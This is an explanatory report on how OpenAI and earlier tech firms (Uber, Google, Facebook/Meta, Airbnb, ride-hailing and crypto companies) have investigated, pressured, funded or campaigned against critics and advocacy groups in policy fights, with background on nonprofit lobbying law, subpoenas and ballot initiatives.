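# How Frontier AI Companies Treat Advocacy Groups and Critics in Policy Fights

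## The companies, the advocacy groups and the tools each has in a policy fight

The frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. As governments began to write rules for these models, the companies met organised opposition from advocacy groups (nonprofits that try to change law, public opinion or company conduct) and from researchers and former employees who share some of the groups' aims. The two sides have fought over bills, ballot measures and, in OpenAI's case, the company's legal form.

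In early August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought subpoenas from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode. Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees, had worked on SB 53, the California law that makes large AI developers disclose their safety practices. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that there were two subpoenas, one addressed to Encode and one to Calvin personally.

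OpenAI was then in a lawsuit with Musk, its co-founder and now its competitor, and wanted to know whether he was backing Encode. Calvin called the episode intimidation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in any litigation (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law*). Both men could be right, since a routine subpoena can still frighten the person who receives it. Judging between them requires knowing who these groups are, what the law lets them do, and why OpenAI had reason to worry about them that summer.

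### The groups and their size

Encode is one of a group of AI safety policy organisations that want legal duties on developers because they think advanced AI could do severe harm. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, and in October 2025 she was still in college and not yet on the full-time staff. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, has the same broad concern and far more money. Its audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 show revenue of $45.4 million and spending of $46.2 million. Of that spending, $26.7 million went to other charities as grants and about $19.5 million to the institute's own programmes and administration. Its 2025 revenue was more than double the $21.3 million listed for 2024 on ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, which draws on tax filings.

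The Midas Project is a watchdog that monitors AI companies and publicises what it finds. It refuses contributions from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, works from Oklahoma. In an undated comment on Manifund's *Tyler Johnston* page, now more than a year old, he said the group had about $50,000 in the bank and pending grants combined, enough for roughly a year.

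Child-safety groups came to AI from older fights about media and advertising. Common Sense Media has rated films, games and apps for parents since 2003 and has about 140 staff. In 2024 it took in $38.0 million and spent $43.6 million, according to ProPublica's *Common Sense Media* page. It also does business with the industry it wants regulated. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in *How Common Sense Media Is Fighting for Kids in the Age of AI* (2025) that 21 business partners, including OpenAI, had paid it about $10 million in a year, a little under a third of its revenue. Its founder, Jim Steyer, says he warns partners that he will go on criticising them. Fairplay is older and much smaller, with total assets of $2.7 million in 2025, according to Grantable's *Fairplay Inc* page. Fairplay (2025) traces its origin to child psychologists' plans in September 2000 to protest at an awards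 ceremony for children's advertising, and for years it was called the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood.

Other opponents of OpenAI had little to do with AI until the company tried to change its structure. The San Francisco Foundation is a community foundation, a charity that pools local donors' money and gives it out in one region. It joined labour advocates, civil-rights organisations and other nonprofits in a coalition called Eyes on OpenAI, which had more than 60 members by January 2026. Consumer groups such as Public Citizen and Ekō, which campaign against corporate conduct in many industries, also campaigned over the restructuring. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it.

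Sunny Gandhi of Encode described OpenAI in October 2025 as a "half a trillion dollar company", but comparing spending is fairer than comparing a company's value with a charity's yearly budget. In December 2025 OpenAI's nonprofit announced a single round of community grants worth $40.5 million. That is nearly as much as the Future of Life Institute, the richest of the policy groups and watchdogs described here, spent in the year.

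### What the law lets a nonprofit do

The Future of Life Institute and Common Sense Media are both 501(c)(3) organisations, charities exempt from tax under that section of the federal tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but the charity must stay out of election campaigns for or against any candidate, and lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of its activities. "Substantial" has no precise definition, so the code offers most charities a fixed scale instead. A charity that elects it may spend on lobbying 20% of the first $500,000 of its yearly spending on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a ceiling of $1 million. A group that spends $1 million a year can therefore put $175,000 into lobbying. Charities reach the ceiling at $17 million of spending, so one as large as Common Sense Media has the same limit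 as one less than half its size. Companies must register and report their federal lobbying, but they can spend any amount on it.

These rules define lobbying narrowly, as attempts to influence specific legislation, including ballot measures. The definition does not cover most research, criticism of a company, a lawsuit, or a letter asking an attorney general to enforce the law. Work like Encode's on SB 53 would count against a charity's lobbying limit, but a campaign to make state officials scrutinise OpenAI's restructuring would not.

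A 501(c)(4), or social welfare organisation, has more freedom. It may lobby without limit for its purposes and take some part in elections as long as that is not its main activity, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions. Advocates often run one of each type side by side.

Neither type generally has to publish its donors' names. A charity of the kind described here reports its large contributors to the tax authorities but may remove their names from the public copy. Since 2020, a 501(c)(4) has not had to report the names to the tax authorities. The Future of Life Institute's accounts show that one donor supplied 99% of its revenue in 2025. That donor was almost certainly the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit whose board includes the institute's executive director, because the accounts also record $45.2 million in grants from it. The accounts do not show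 who funded Lightcone. This confidentiality protects donors who fear reprisals, but it also helps companies hide that they are paying for a campaign under somebody else's name.

### Subpoenas, amicus briefs and ballot initiatives

A subpoena is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. During the discovery stage of an American civil lawsuit, each side can require evidence from the other and from outsiders. A subpoena to an outsider, like the one Calvin received, is called a third-party subpoena. In federal court, a party's lawyer can issue one without a judge reviewing it first. The recipient must then comply, object or ask a court to cancel it, any of which usually means paying a lawyer.

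Governments also issue subpoenas in their own investigations. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced one to OpenAI at the start of October 2026, with questions about cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. An attorney general who issues a subpoena is enforcing public law and answers to voters for how he does it, while a company that subpoenas its critics in a lawsuit is pursuing its own case.

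An amicus brief ("friend of the court") is a written argument from someone outside a lawsuit who wants to influence the ruling. The filer does not become a party and cannot demand evidence. Encode had filed one in Musk's case that supported some of his arguments. Advocacy groups commonly file such briefs, but this one is why OpenAI's lawyers had noticed Encode.

A ballot initiative is a proposed law or constitutional amendment that goes to voters if its proponents gather enough petition signatures. In California a proposed statute needs signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and an amendment needs 8%. Paying people to gather that many signatures costs millions of dollars, more than a group like Encode can afford without a wealthy backer. The proponents can withdraw a measure until it formally qualifies for the ballot. Much of an initiative's use comes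 from this option, because the other side may offer a bill or a deal in exchange for withdrawal.

### Why OpenAI needed two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later built a business under it. In a filing against Musk, OpenAI (2025) described its operating company as a Delaware company, formed in 2018, with its principal place of business in San Francisco. Under American law, a charity has no shareholders and must use its assets for its stated purpose. Donors often have no right to sue if the charity misuses those assets, so the state attorney general acts for the public. An attorney general who believes that a charity is selling its assets too cheaply, or abandoning its purpose, can go to court to stop the deal. OpenAI could not safely complete its restructuring while the attorney general of either Delaware or California objected. Outside groups could therefore obstruct the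 restructuring by persuading either attorney general to object, without needing a majority in a legislature or a lawsuit of their own.

The coalition formed after OpenAI explored giving up nonprofit control altogether. In October 2025 its business instead became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control and a 26% stake. That stake makes up most of the foundation's roughly $130 billion in assets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Both attorneys general allowed the deal, with conditions on oversight.

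Many of the critics were not satisfied. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation compared the outcome with the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers in California became for-profit companies and their charitable assets went to new foundations with separate governance. The OpenAI Foundation shares all but one of its board members with the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, defended the overlap by saying that the nonprofit's stake, and therefore its giving, grows as the company succeeds. A larger stake would not resolve Bell's complaint, which was about who decides how the charity uses its money.

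### How companies respond, and when the response is contestable

A company that faces critics of this kind has a range of responses open to it.

| Response | What the company does |
| --- | --- |
| Ignore | Gives no answer and carries on |
| Argue | Disputes the critic's case, in public or before lawmakers |
| Discredit | Attacks the critic's motives, funding or competence |
| Investigate | Collects information about the critic, through research or legal demands |
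| Litigate | Sues the critic, or fights it in court |
| Fund | Gives money to the critic or to groups close to it |
| Bargain | Offers a concession so that the critic drops or softens a demand |
| Cooperate | Works with the critic on a shared aim |

Companies mix these tools, sometimes with the same opponent in the same month. While SB 53 was under negotiation, OpenAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom's office urging California to treat a developer as compliant if it had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Calvin thought this could have exempted OpenAI from key requirements. He may have been right, but asking for a weaker law is ordinary politics, and Encode was lobbying for a stronger one. Grants can be ordinary too. PICO California, a faith-based organising network in the Eyes on OpenAI coalition, received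 $450,000 from OpenAI's nonprofit with no limits on its advocacy beyond the usual 501(c)(3) rules, and its director said it would stay active in the coalition.

A company's response is usually open to objection because of how the company carries it out, for example in secret. If a company secretly pays another group to make an argument, readers can't discount it as they could if it came under OpenAI's or Google's name. Some arrangements are only partly disclosed. Common Sense Media announced its partnership with OpenAI in January 2025 but declined to give the financial terms.

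The burden of a legal demand depends as much on the target's size as on the demand itself. A $50,000 legal bill would be trivial to OpenAI but would have used up all the money Johnston reported for The Midas Project. Any lawsuit imposes some burden, so the fair test of a demand is whether the company could have learned what it needed by asking for less.

Accuracy matters most in claims about funding, because a false one can discredit a critic without addressing the critic's argument. Kwon asked whether Encode was working with OpenAI's commercial competitors, a reasonable question about a group that had filed a brief on Musk's side. But implying that it was requires evidence, and Calvin says that Musk does not fund Encode.

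Retaliation means using a power against someone because they spoke, when the power exists for another purpose. It is the hardest charge to prove because it depends on motive, which companies seldom write down, so outsiders have to infer it from timing and scope. Calvin says OpenAI's subpoena, issued in a lawsuit about the company's founding mission and governance, asked for his private communications about SB 53 while the bill was still before the legislature. A subpoena that asked only about money from Musk would have been much easier to defend.

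## 2014–2023: how Uber, Google and Facebook investigated and pressured critics

Calvin accused OpenAI, a rich company, of using its resources to intimidate a small critic. Uber, Google and Facebook had already faced similar accusations, and those disputes produced court orders, internal emails and admissions by executives.

### Uber: a plan for journalists, then an investigation of a plaintiff

At a dinner in Manhattan in November 2014, Emil Michael, Uber's senior vice president for business, suggested spending a million dollars to hit back at reporters who criticised the ride-hailing company. The money would pay for four journalists and four opposition researchers to look into the reporters' families and personal lives. Ben Smith, the editor-in-chief of BuzzFeed, was a guest and published the remarks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Can Uber afford to have this many enemies?* relayed Smith's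 account that Michael singled out Sarah Lacy, a technology reporter who had sharply criticised Uber, and said the team could expose a specific claim about her personal life.

CNN (2014) reported that Michael had thought the dinner was off the record, but Smith said nobody from Uber had told him so. Michael apologised on Twitter and telephoned Lacy, though according to Poynter (2014) he hung up when she refused to speak off the record. Uber distanced itself from his remarks and denied that it investigates journalists. A spokeswoman said company policy let staff look at users' data only for legitimate business purposes. BuzzFeed pointed out that an Uber executive had already looked at a BuzzFeed reporter's data without her permission (Nguyen, *Uber Exec*).

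Smith had reported only a suggestion, and the immediate result for Uber was bad publicity. But thirteen months later, the company paid for a secret investigation of an opponent. On 16 December 2015 Spencer Meyer, a conservationist associated with Yale University, brought a class action against Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and chief executive. Meyer claimed that Uber's pricing algorithm amounted to price-fixing (Fortune, 2016).

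The federal judge in the case, Rakoff (2016), gave an account in *Opinion and Order* that neither side disputed. Right after Meyer sued, Uber's general counsel asked the chief security officer whether the company could find out more about him. The security officer passed the request on, adding that anyone who could do it "well and under the radar" would be fine. Uber then hired Ergo, a New York firm whose managing partners included a former CIA chief strategy officer. Uber's director of investigations asked Ergo to describe the job in general terms to keep it "discreet from a discovery perspective", presumably meaning that the paperwork should reveal little if Meyer's lawyers obtained it.

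Ergo promised a report that "highlights all derogatories". It would also try to find out whether Meyer's lawyer, Andrew Schmidt, was really behind the lawsuit. Its investigator approached 28 acquaintances and colleagues of the two men and lied about why he was calling. He told some of them that he was profiling rising conservation researchers or promising labour lawyers, and he told Meyer's landlord that he was studying the property market. He interviewed eight people by telephone and recorded them without their knowledge. He asked, among other things, whether Meyer had any personal issues that might affect his professional reputation.

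The report was nearly all positive or neutral about Meyer, although Ergo told Uber that he might be "particularly sensitive" to publicity that hurt his professional reputation. By then Meyer's side had heard about the calls. In January 2016 Kalanick's outside lawyer, relying on wrong information from Uber's own lawyers, told them, "Whoever is behind these calls, it is not us." A month later, after Meyer's side prepared to seek a subpoena against Ergo, the lawyer admitted that Uber had hired the firm.

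Uber and Ergo then tried to withhold Ergo's documents as work product, material a party prepares for litigation and can normally keep from its opponent. Rakoff ordered them to hand the documents over. Uber had said it commissioned the investigation to check whether Meyer was a safety threat to Kalanick or other employees, so it could not also claim the documents were preparation for the lawsuit. Meyer also had a substantial need for the documents and no other practical way to learn what Ergo had done.

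Rakoff's last ground was the crime-fraud exception, which removes the protection from documents that further a crime or fraud. Ergo objected that civil fraud in New York requires a financial loss and that nobody had lost anything. Rakoff answered that, by that reasoning, a client could ask a lawyer for help cheating someone out of money and keep the exchange confidential. He called Ergo's conduct "fraudulent and arguably criminal". Ergo had lied and had no private investigator's licence, and some of the people it recorded had telephone numbers from Connecticut and New Hampshire, where both parties must consent to a recording.

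The judge also had Uber's emails, and he was "profoundly skeptical" of the company's safety explanation because nothing in the documents supported it. He thought it more likely that Uber wanted damaging personal information it could use to intimidate Meyer and his lawyer or to turn the court against them.

Rakoff barred Uber and Kalanick, with their consent, from using Ergo's findings in the case. He also barred them and Ergo from running further background investigations through false pretences, illegal secret recordings or other unlawful or unethical means. Uber agreed to pay Meyer an undisclosed sum for his legal costs from the affair, so the judge did not have to decide whether Uber's lawyers had failed to supervise Ergo. Fortune (2016) reported that the defendants accepted the ban on using the findings on condition that they admitted no wrongdoing.

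Research into an opponent remained lawful. Rakoff let Uber keep seeking information relevant to the case, such as whether Meyer was suitable to represent a class of customers. Uber's main loss was secrecy, because Rakoff let Meyer's lawyers question three Uber staff under oath and quoted the company's internal emails at length in his opinion.

### Google and New America: displeasure or pressure?

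The case against Google depends on a private conversation. Axios' *Researcher parts ways with Google-funded think tank* (2017) reported that Google was funding many of the groups that worked on technology policy in Washington. One was the think tank New America, whose founding board members included Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company. Google and Schmidt's family foundation had given it $21 million. New America also housed Open Markets, a programme on monopoly power run by Barry Lynn, who thought regulators should break up Google's businesses.

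The dispute began in 2016, when Lynn organised a conference on corporate concentration with Senator Elizabeth Warren as the main speaker. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's president, wrote to him that the organisation was trying to expand its relationship with Google and that he was "imperiling funding for others". She asked why Google had received no warning. In his reply, which The Intercept (2017) obtained, Lynn said that he had told colleagues about the event, that it was public, and that New America did not normally alert companies to its events or articles.

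In June 2017 the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results, and Lynn put out a 150-word statement applauding the fine. According to Lynn, Schmidt called Slaughter to complain. A couple of days after the statement, she told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave. She offered him two months to spin it off quietly, with an agreed story and no disparagement on either side, but he went to the *New York Times*. On 30 August, the day the newspaper published his account, she fired him.

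Lynn had written to Slaughter after their June meeting that he understood her to mean Open Markets had to leave because of Google's reaction. She denied this at the time and again in public. In *New America's Response to the New York Times*, Slaughter (2017) said that Google already knew Open Markets' views, and she blamed Lynn's "repeated refusal" to meet New America's standards of openness and collegiality. Google denied any role in the decision and said that Schmidt had never threatened to cut off funding. Its spokeswoman would not deny that Schmidt was displeased, but she told The Intercept that "displeasure and pressure are two totally different things" (*Google-Funded Think Tank Fired Google Critics After They Dared Criticize Google*, 2017).

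The emails make Lynn's and Slaughter's accounts look closer than the two claimed, though they don't show Schmidt demanding anything. Slaughter complained that Lynn gave too little notice when his programme's work affected other programmes, but in 2016 the effect she had worried about was on a donor. An expectation to give notice of such effects puts more pressure on someone who studies Google than on someone who studies a company that gives New America no money, even if Google never asks for anything.

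Cohen (2018), in *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?*, reported the strongest evidence on Slaughter's side. A consultant hired by the think tank's board interviewed nearly 40 people connected with it. Most of the employees he spoke to were confident of its intellectual independence and, he reported, did not see Lynn's departure as the result of funder pressure. But few of them can have known what Schmidt said to Slaughter. Cohen also reported the experience of Franklin Foer, a New America fellow with a forthcoming book attacking the big technology companies. Foer said the think tank backed away from his book for fear of Google, then pointed to it as proof of independence once the scandal broke. New America disputed his account and said it had promoted the book heavily.

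The affair hurt New America more than Google. Several fellows left, and New America began to publish how much each donor gives and for what purpose. Google suffered some embarrassment and gained a more prominent opponent in Lynn, who within weeks was running an independent Open Markets Institute. *'Censored' by Google, Barry Lynn Doubles Down on Anti-Monopoly Crusade* (Morris, 2017) called him a "canny PR strategist".

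### Facebook and Definers: true facts about funding and what they implied

In January 2018 George Soros, the financier and funder of liberal causes, attacked Facebook in a speech at Davos. The company had not heard such criticism from him before and wanted to know whether he had a financial motive. When a coalition called Freedom from Facebook later began to campaign against the company, it also wanted to know who was behind the campaign. Facebook asked Definers Public Affairs, a Republican consultancy that offered political-style opposition research to companies, to investigate both questions.

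Definers gave reporters a two-page document titled "Freedom From Facebook Potential Funding", according to Ioanes in *Here's how Facebook tried to tie George Soros to an anti-Facebook group*. Gizmodo called it a set of cherry-picked news clippings that conflated Soros with the campaign. Elliot Schrage, Facebook's departing head of policy and communications, later explained its purpose in a memo to staff, which Mediaite excerpted in *Facebook Acknowledges They Asked Firm to Do Work on George Soros*. He said Definers had learned that Soros was funding several of the coalition's members, and that its documents were meant to show the campaign "was not simply a spontaneous grassroots movement".

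Several claims run together here, and they differ in how much support they had.

| Claim | Support | Judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soros opposed Facebook | His speech at Davos | True and already public |
| Soros funded some groups in the coalition | Definers' research, according to Schrage | Fair to report if accurate |
| Soros funded the campaign itself | The title offered only "potential" funding | Unproven |
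| The groups criticised Facebook because Soros paid them | None | Insinuation |

The document relied on readers inferring the third and fourth claims from the second. A foundation may support a civil-rights group for years for work unrelated to Facebook, and the group may then join a campaign on its own. To show that Soros funded the campaign, Definers would have needed to find a grant made for it or evidence that he had asked his grantees to take part. Even a grant would not show that the groups criticized Facebook because they were paid, since donors usually pick groups that already agree with them. The groups' funding also had no bearing on whether Facebook was too powerful.

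Schrage's own wording was defensible, because established organisations had formed the coalition and it was not spontaneous. BuzzFeed News' *This Document Is Some Of The Research Facebook Commissioned On George Soros* described the Definers research that it published as "largely innocuous". But accurate clippings can still mislead when someone selects and arranges them to suggest a conclusion that none of them supports. Naming Soros added to the harm because he is a frequent target of antisemitic conspiracy theories, as Fleishman (2018) pointed out in *Facebook Fires PR Firm That Tried Linking the Social Network’s Opponents*. Those theories often claim that he secretly directs protest movements. The same four claims are worth separating in the later arguments about who pays for AI safety groups.

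Facebook's executives took two weeks to explain their role fully. After the *New York Times* exposed the work in mid-November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said that the communications team had hired Definers, that he had learned of the firm from the newspaper, and that he had ended the contract. Schrage then accepted the blame in his memo, writing that Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, had relied on him "to manage this without controversy". He also argued, MediaPost reported, that it would be "irresponsible and unprofessional" for Facebook not to understand its critics' backgrounds and possible conflicts of interest.

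Sandberg maintained that she had nothing to do with hiring Definers. In a comment published with *Elliot Schrage on Definers* (Schrage, 2018), she took "full responsibility" for the communications team's work. She also conceded that some of Definers' work had ended up in company material, according to Price in *Facebook's outgoing policy and comms boss says he's to blame*. At the end of the month Facebook confirmed that she had asked her staff to research whether Soros was shorting its stock (betting that the price would fall). Meyer (2018), in *Facebook Researched George Soros on Sheryl Sandberg’s Orders, Says Report*, thought this undermined her attempts to distance herself. Her statements can all be true, because she could have asked about Soros without knowing which firm would look into him. Still, anyone who had heard only that she did not hire Definers would have underestimated her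 part. Schrage had announced in June that he was leaving, so taking the blame probably hurt him less than it would have hurt her.

Facebook lost a consultancy and some of its staff's trust over the affair. One employee told CNN (2018) that morale was low, especially in the Washington office, and that leaks to the press had become more frequent. The president of Soros's Open Society Foundations wrote to Sandberg to protest. Zuckerberg and Sandberg asked Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, to review the company's work with communications consultants and propose principles for that work.

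### Targeted Victory and the campaign against TikTok

Even after that review, the company, by then renamed Meta, hired another Republican consultancy, Targeted Victory, for a campaign that hid Meta's role. In 2022 Meta was losing young users to TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, and wanted to shift some of the heavy criticism it faced in Washington onto its rival. A director at Targeted Victory wrote in an email quoted by Gruber (2022) that Meta was "the current punching bag" but that TikTok was "the real threat".

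The *Washington Post* uncovered the campaign in March 2022 in an investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). Targeted Victory worked with dozens of public relations firms to place news stories and opinion pieces against TikTok, especially in important congressional districts. It helped arrange a letter in the *Denver Post* from a "concerned" new parent about TikTok's effect on children. It also submitted letters to local papers that praised Facebook without mentioning that a firm working for Meta was involved.

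Targeted Victory promoted a story about a "Slap a Teacher" challenge on TikTok that never existed, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Sponsored Campaign Against TikTok, Washington Post* (2022). An editor or a member of Congress would want to know that a competitor's consultants had helped produce a parent's letter about TikTok, even if the parent's worry was sincere and justified.

The known consequence for Meta was embarrassment, which its history made worse. Associated Press (2022) mentioned the campaign alongside the Definers affair and a 2011 episode in which Facebook hired a public relations firm to plant stories attacking Google's privacy practices.

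### Common methods, unequal evidence

In each completed case, there was an intermediary between the company and its target. Uber used Ergo and Facebook used consultancies, while any pressure from Google reached Lynn through the head of his own organisation. Using intermediaries made denial easy, and the denials were not always dishonest. Kalanick's lawyer, for example, believed what he said about the calls. It also meant that the public did not know which client the people doing the work answered to. Michael had wanted the same secrecy in 2014, when he told guests at the dinner that nobody would know Uber was behind the research.

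The companies also attacked their opponents' reputations more than their arguments. Meyer's private life was irrelevant to whether Uber fixed prices, and Soros's grants were irrelevant to Facebook's market power. The TikTok campaign fits this description less well because it targeted a competitor and some concerns about children's use of the app were legitimate.

The cases differ widely in legality. Rakoff found fraud in Ergo's methods. Schrage said Definers used public information in its work on Soros, and a donor may generally stop funding a think tank because it dislikes the research. None of the three companies sued a critic in these disputes, whereas X Corp., Musk's social media company, later sued nonprofits that had studied its platform.

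How guilty each company looks also depends on who could demand its documents. Meyer was a party to a lawsuit, so he could ask a judge for Uber's emails and put its staff under oath. If he had been an outside critic without a lawsuit, Uber's January 2016 denial might well have stood. Lynn had only his own correspondence with Slaughter and could not find out what Schmidt had written or said to her. The evidence in the Facebook cases comes from leaks to reporters and from what executives then chose to admit.

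## 2015–2025: campaign methods from home-sharing, ride-hailing and crypto reach AI

Between 2015 and 2024, home-sharing, ride-hailing and cryptocurrency companies learned to use elections against people who wanted to regulate them. Election campaigns are public, unlike the secret work by Uber's investigators and Facebook's consultants, which hurt both companies when it was exposed. American law also puts few limits on what a company may spend on campaigns. Some of the same strategists and investors then took these methods into AI.

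### Airbnb turns its users into a constituency

In November 2015, San Francisco voted on Proposition F, a ballot initiative to cap short-term rentals at 75 days a year. Airbnb spent $8.5 million against it, while supporters raised less than $1 million (CNNMoney, 2015).

Airbnb had hired Chris Lehane, a former crisis manager in Bill Clinton's White House, as a consultant. According to the Daily Herald's *Airbnb's Chris Lehane rewriting Silicon Valley's political playbook*, Lehane was surprised to learn that 130,000 people in San Francisco had hosted or stayed through Airbnb. The company already knew how to reach these people, whereas most campaigns have to search for their supporters. It spent $5.6 million on organising and communicating with hosts and guests.

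Nicole Derse, whose firm was the lead consultant, described the rest of the campaign in Campaigns & Elections' *How Airbnb Became A Mobilizing Tool In A Tech-Powered Victory*. Her first poll had Proposition F ahead 46% to 44%, and no single argument was enough to beat it. So the campaign attacked its lesser provisions, such as the financial incentives it gave neighbours to sue each other, called the whole measure "too extreme", and ran television advertisements showing a creepy neighbour with binoculars. Voters rejected it by 111,348 votes to 88,945, according to Ballotpedia's *City of San Francisco Initiative to Restrict Short Term Rentals (November 2015)*.

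Derse reported that 81% of the hosts her team contacted went on to vote. This doesn't show that the contact made them vote, since people whose income depends on a measure have a good reason to vote anyway.

After the vote, Lehane told reporters that the opposition was "the hotel industry". Two hotel associations had given the opposition $74,000 between them, and its organiser said that another $300,000 came from dues-paying hotel workers such as housekeepers and cooks. Derse, who opposed them, described the coalition's members as tenant activists, wealthy property owners and neighbours who disliked visitors. Like Facebook's consultants with Soros, Lehane mistook a minor source of funds for the motive of a whole coalition. Airbnb also tried to keep itself out of view. "Airbnb was not on the ballot yesterday, the hosts were on the ballot," its chief executive, Brian Chesky, told an audience,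 as Lev-Ram (2015) reported in *Airbnb's Chesky*.

Lehane, by then Airbnb's head of global policy, announced plans for 100 clubs of hosts and guests around the world and compared their potential strength with that of the National Rifle Association. The comparison was also a warning to politicians. Airbnb had helped set up more than 60 clubs by mid-2016, according to Time. The hosts were defending their own income, so the clubs were not fake grassroots groups, but they depended on Airbnb's staff and money.

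Airbnb's opponents lost the vote but still got much of the enforcement they wanted. San Francisco tightened its existing law so that platforms faced fines of up to $1,000 for each illegal booking. Airbnb sued, lost its three main arguments in court and settled. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Deal protects homes, clears way for city enforcement* (2017) noted that the city had only 2,100 registered hosts, although Airbnb alone had more than 8,000 listings. Reed's *Airbnb clear to operate in San Francisco after compromise* (2018) reported that registration became compulsory for every listing in January 2018, and that city officials said it had dented Airbnb's business.

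### Proposition 22: overriding a law and recruiting its natural defenders

Ride-hailing companies went further and wrote their own initiative. In 2019 California's legislature was preparing to pass AB 5, a bill that would make it much harder for Uber, Lyft and DoorDash to treat drivers as independent contractors. The three companies each put $30 million into campaign accounts while still seeking a compromise. Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 22, App-Based Drivers as Contractors and Labor Policies Initiative (2020)* quotes a Lyft spokesman who said the companies were focused on a deal but confident about going to the voters "if necessary". Lawmakers therefore negotiated knowing that the companies could pay for a campaign to overrule them. They passed AB 5 without an exemption, and the companies filed Proposition 22.

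The Yes campaign, funded almost entirely by the companies, raised $205.4 million, then a record for a California initiative. The No campaign, funded mainly by unions, raised $18.9 million. In November 2020, 58.6% of voters approved the measure, which kept drivers as contractors and gave them some benefits. Legislators could amend it only with a seven-eighths majority in each chamber, which made the measure hard for the sponsors of AB 5 to change. A judge ruled the measure unenforceable in 2021, but an appeals court restored nearly all of it in 2023, and the California Supreme Court upheld it in July 2024.

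Most of California's app-based drivers were people of colour, so civil-rights groups were natural critics of Prop. 22, and several national ones opposed it. The Yes campaign looked for allies among civil-rights groups in the state. Its best-known endorser was Alice Huffman, president of the California NAACP. Uber emailed its customers a message that featured her under the title "Why communities of color support Prop. 22".

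The campaign was also paying a consulting firm that Huffman ran with her sister. The firm had received $95,000 by 9 October, according to CNET's *Uber, Lyft paid nearly $100K to firm of NAACP leader* (2020). That was less than 0.05% of what the campaign raised. The campaign said Huffman was helping with outreach to communities of colour. CalMatters, in an investigation carried by KQED, called her dual role "unusual — but legal" and noted that she claimed to take only clients who agreed with the NAACP's positions.

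She may well have believed in the measure. Other Black organisations endorsed it too, including Black Lives Matter Sacramento, as Capital & Main's *Racial Justice Activists Split Over Proposition 22* reported. But voters often rely on an endorsement because they assume the endorser is independent, and the campaign did not disclose in its appeals that it was paying her firm.

Veena Dubal, a law professor at UC Hastings in San Francisco, supported AB 5 and criticised Proposition 22. The Los Angeles Times column *How millions from Uber and Lyft are funding the harassment* (2020) said that she faced abuse on Twitter, some of it "overtly encouraged" by the Yes campaign. People falsely accused her of writing AB 5. Somebody published her home address, and local police began regular patrols near her house.

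An opposition researcher working for the campaign also used California's public records law to ask her university for her messages. The request, *PRA Request UC Hastings July 2020* (2020), covered emails and texts containing terms such as "AB 5", "gig economy" and "Uber" over nine months, starting on 29 October 2019, the day the companies filed their initiative. There is a reasonable argument for such a request, because public employees in California may not use public resources to campaign on a ballot measure. Anyone may file one without going to court. But a professor who expects a company's researcher to read her correspondence has a reason to write less to the unions and legislators she advises, even if she has broken no rule.

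### Fairshake and the threat to politicians

Crypto companies had no large group of hosts or drivers to organise, and most voters gave little thought to how Congress regulated digital currencies. Their main political committee, Fairshake, instead relied on politicians' fear of losing elections. It is a super PAC, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the model as a massive war chest that the industry uses to punish candidates who favour regulation and to help allies in both parties. Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on congressional races in 2024.

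Fairshake's advertisements seldom mentioned crypto. In early 2024 Fairshake spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California. Porter was an ally of Elizabeth Warren, the crypto industry's best-known critic in Congress. The advertisements called Porter a bully and a liar and attacked her over campaign donations. Voters see such an advertisement as an attack on a candidate's character, while other politicians, who know who paid for it, learn that they could face similar attacks if they oppose the industry.

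Porter's defeat is weak evidence that the method worked, though its supporters treated it as proof. She came third with about 15% of the vote, while Adam Schiff, a fellow Democrat, and Steve Garvey, a Republican, each took nearly 32%. Only the top two advanced to the general election, so Porter would have had to double her vote to qualify. Schiff had much more money than Porter and spent some of it on advertisements presenting Garvey as his main rival, which helped unite Republicans behind Garvey. Fairshake's spending surely didn't help Porter, but she would probably have lost anyway.

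Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, is a closer case. Fairshake spent more than $40 million against him in 2024, and Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* says it made an example of him. Brown lost by less than four points, so the money could conceivably have decided the race. But Donald Trump carried Ohio by 11 points on the same day, and Brown did far better than his party. He won a Senate seat again in November 2026, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

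The threat can work even if the spending decided neither race. A candidate considering whether to sponsor a crypto bill sees that Porter, a critic, drew $10 million of attacks and lost. The candidate may decide that the issue isn't worth the risk without studying why Porter lost.

### Who carried the methods into AI

Lehane is the clearest personal link between these industries and AI. After Airbnb, he worked at a crypto investment firm and advised the industry on its political work, including Fairshake. In 2024 he joined the board of Coinbase, a crypto exchange and one of Fairshake's largest donors. He joined OpenAI the same year and took charge of global affairs there. OpenAI later filed its own California ballot initiative, on chatbots and children.

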